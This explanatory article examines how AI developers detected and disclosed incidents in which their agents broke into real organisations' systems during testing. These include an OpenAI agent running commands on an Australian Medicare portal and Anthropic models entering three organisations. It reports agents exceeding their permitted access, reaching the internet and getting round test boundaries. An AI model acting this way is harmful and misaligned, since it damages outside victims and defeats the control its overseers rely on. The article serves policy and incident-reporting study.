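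On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found the incident when it reviewed old records after the Hugging Face attack, and its security team had documented it by 12 August.

OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at 2:42 am on 10 September, using an address where the public can report security flaws. The company described a "security vulnerability" and explained that a model had run instructions on the server and read internal files. OpenAI had found no evidence that the model had seen patients' records, and it offered a briefing.

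Agency staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, told the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber security agency, at 5:26 pm, and took the portal offline at 6 pm. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it on 19 September, nine days after the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public later that month.

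On 6 October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney and called the company's response "not good enough". He said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before it contacted anyone, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that he said the email had gone to a technical inbox and not to ministers because staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and had looked for technical counterparts.

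The inquiry's chair, Jo Briskey, called the incident "utterly unacceptable". The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reported that Albanese had already said he was deeply disappointed by the delay.

Services Australia needed to know which portal had the flaw, but not why the agent had acted as it did. Checking facts first has some merit, because a vague message that an AI may have entered a government computer could cause alarm and give the agency little to work with. The agency took less than six days to get from an unread email to switching the portal off. If OpenAI had written on 12 August and the agency had moved at the same speed, the portal would have been offline by about 18 August, four weeks earlier. In those four weeks, anyone else who found the flaw could have used it without a password.

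Hugging Face's behaviour is also evidence against waiting to publish. It disclosed the incident publicly three days after shutting out the intruder, and said it did not know who was responsible or whether customers had lost data.

Australian officials caused some of the later delay. On 18 September a member of the minister's staff worried that OpenAI might publicise the incident. Services Australia's security chief planned to ask the company to publish nothing without mutual agreement. Keeping quiet about a flawed portal protects people while it is still online. That reason for silence mostly no longer applied once the agency had switched the portal off, although staff were still checking the logs for anything OpenAI had missed.

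### Anthropic, Meta and Google

Anthropic looked for incidents of its own because of OpenAI's announcement on 21 July. It reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, and found six runs, across three incidents, in which a model had entered real organisations' systems. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic urged other AI developers to do similar reviews.

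The earliest of these incidents dated from April. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic had discovered them only that week and told the three organisations on Monday 27 July. By that account, Anthropic told the organisations almost as soon as it knew, and it told the public three days later, on Thursday 30 July.

The Inquirer reported that none of the victims had noticed the break-ins, while State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* (2026) reported that two had not. Either way, at least two organisations learned of a break-in up to four months old only because Anthropic told them. Anthropic declined to name the victims, which may have been what they wanted, but it means that nobody can ask them when they heard or whether the notice was useful, as Australia's parliament could.

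Much less is public about the other two developers, Meta and Google. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) mentions that Meta had also acknowledged that its models hacked real systems during testing, but gives no date for the intrusion, its discovery or any notice to the victims. According to Rankiteo, a website that collects breach reports, Google confirmed on 19 September that its Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies. These sources give little basis for judging how quickly either company reports its incidents.

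The Google and Anthropic cases both happened in tests run by Irregular, an outside security firm whose set-up had mistakenly given the models access to the internet. Anthropic told Irregular about its incidents on 27 July, 54 days before Google's confirmation. Google may have known about its own case for much of that time. If it did not, a warning to all of Irregular's clients could have prompted it to check in July.

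### Where the time went

A developer can report an incident late because it took time to detect the incident, to understand it, or to tell anyone once it understood. The dates show roughly how much of the delay came from each.

| Case | From the intrusion to the developer's knowledge | From knowledge to telling the victim | From telling the victim to publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 9 days | Same day | 1 day |
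| OpenAI and the Medicare portal | At most 54 days | At least 29 days | About 2 weeks |
| Anthropic, earliest incident | 88 to 117 days | About a day | 3 days |
| Meta and Google | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Detection took longer than any other step in all three cases with known dates. Anthropic was the fastest to report after learning of an intrusion, but the slowest when measured from the intrusion itself. The victims had reason to care more about the total time since the intrusion, because an unrepaired flaw is dangerous whether or not the developer knows about it.

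The nine days in the Hugging Face case don't show that OpenAI had trouble understanding the signals it already had. Its monitors had caught the agents misbehaving in June and early July, but it was short of people who could put those signals together. One team saw agents on the internet in May, and the company's leaders learned what that meant in July, so what OpenAI "knew", and when, depends on which group one counts.

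Only the Medicare case shows a long delay between discovery and reporting. A reporting deadline can directly shorten only this kind of delay, because deadlines such as California's 15 days normally run from discovery. Existing laws might not have applied to these cases anyway, since the intrusions injured nobody and an internal model carried out most of the activity.

### What aviation and nuclear power do differently

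Airlines and nuclear plants have reported accidents to public authorities for decades. The American rules are among the most detailed.

| | US aviation | US nuclear power |
|---|---|---|
| First notice | Immediately, for an accident or a listed serious incident | Local officials within 15 minutes of declaring an emergency, the regulator within an hour |
| Fuller account | The operator's written report within 10 days of an accident | The plant's written report, usually within 60 days |
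| Protection for people who report | Usually no penalty for an honest mistake reported within 10 days | Employers may not punish workers who raise safety concerns |
| Near misses | Some compulsory, many more through a confidential voluntary scheme | Compulsory within hours if a safety system could have failed |

In both industries the first notice is short and the explanation comes later. An airline reports an engine failure before it knows the cause. Kwon told the Australian inquiry that OpenAI had now learned that it is better to inform people "even with partial information". AI developers can easily adopt this practice, as long as they label the first account as provisional. OpenAI's mistaken explanation of why its agents attacked Hugging Face did little harm, because an outside investigation corrected it five weeks later.

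Nuclear plants also have a deadline for declaring an emergency. Each plant agrees in advance on specific conditions that count as one, such as a certain level of radiation or the loss of all electrical power. Once the instruments show one of these conditions, operators have 15 minutes to declare an emergency, even if they don't know the cause. An AI developer could write similar rules. If OpenAI's rules had listed an agent reaching the internet without permission, its team would have had to raise the alarm in May instead of deciding whether the behaviour was serious.

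Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics have been able to report mistakes and near misses confidentially to NASA. NASA, which is not the aviation regulator, removes names before sharing what it learns. The regulator generally does not fine or suspend people for unintentional violations they report to NASA within ten days. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents, so an airline cannot use the scheme to avoid responsibility for a crash.

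Through a similar scheme for AI, OpenAI could have told other developers about the message board in May or June. That would not have prevented Anthropic's incidents in April, but Anthropic might have found them sooner, since it took only six days to find them once OpenAI had spoken publicly.

Removing names would protect people less well here because there are so few frontier developers. The immunity would also have to stop once the agent entered someone else's system. Otherwise a company could file a confidential report and never tell the victim.

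The Frontier Model Forum's worry that trivial reports will bury serious ones also applies here, because agents routinely try to get around obstacles in their tests. Nuclear regulators handle this by sorting events by severity, requiring a report within an hour for an emergency and within four or eight hours for lesser events. A similar scheme for AI might set the shortest deadline for cases where an agent entered an outside system, a longer one for cases where it reached the internet but entered nothing, and a monthly count for attempts that safeguards blocked.

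Both industries also have investigators whose scope the company does not control. After a serious air accident in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board decides what to examine and can compel people to hand over evidence. The airline and the manufacturer supply technical help but do not write the conclusions. METR and Redwood had generous access to OpenAI's data, but OpenAI chose the dates and could remove non-public facts. A government investigator could have asked why the alert in June did not stop the test. The investigation would probably also have been much slower. Air accident investigations often last a year or more, and by then developers may have replaced the models involved.

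The comparison with aviation and nuclear power fails because AI incidents can be harder to detect. People notice a plane crash, and reactors have instruments designed to reveal the failures that engineers expect. An AI agent can enter a website and leave without anyone at the developer or the website noticing. When a member of the inquiry suggested that the Medicare breach might never have been discovered without OpenAI's email, Kwon agreed. A duty to report AI incidents quickly would therefore achieve little without a duty to look for them.

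### What the companies have changed

By October, OpenAI was reviewing its agents' work back to November 2025, about 50 petabytes of data, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. It had told more than 100 organisations around the world about security incidents involving its agents. That total does not show how long each organisation had waited to be told, or how many had already noticed the incident.

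Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training, with an alarm if one uses the internet in a way it should not. When an agent hacked a New South Wales government system in late September or early October, the company alerted the state within 48 hours. This is a large improvement on the 83 days for the Medicare portal, but it is only one case, and OpenAI was under intense scrutiny in Australia at the time.

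OpenAI is also writing a list of warning signs that staff must escalate according to severity, such as attempts to get round a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents. The new procedure will specify who can stop a test and who arranges to notify victims. OpenAI says it will coordinate these notices "where appropriate", so it could still decide not to send one.

OpenAI has adopted time limits for telling the public about incidents. According to press coverage that the Australian minister's staff discussed in September, it will publish incidents that are ready for disclosure within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. If the longer limit had applied to the Medicare breach from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to publish by 28 August, 13 days before it told Services Australia. The limit is therefore safe only if OpenAI tells the victim first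 and leaves it time to fix the vulnerability.

Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the inquiry that the company had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts for break-ins like those at the Australian government's websites and found none. Outsiders cannot verify this. A week before the hearing, Alan Chan of GovAI argued that the public could not fully rely on developers to report on the safety of their own models (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*).

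OpenAI told the inquiry it would welcome compulsory reporting because this would set clear expectations. The Australian government was considering such a scheme, and by late November it had set up a taskforce and a rapid review of the breach. Information Age expected the episode to strengthen the case for the AI safety law the government hopes to introduce in 2027. A law that only punished late reports would give developers a reason not to search their records, since they would only have to report the incidents they found. Legislators could avoid this by requiring regular searches, letting an auditor repeat them on a sample of the records, and treating a company more leniently if it finds an old incident itself and tells the victim at once.
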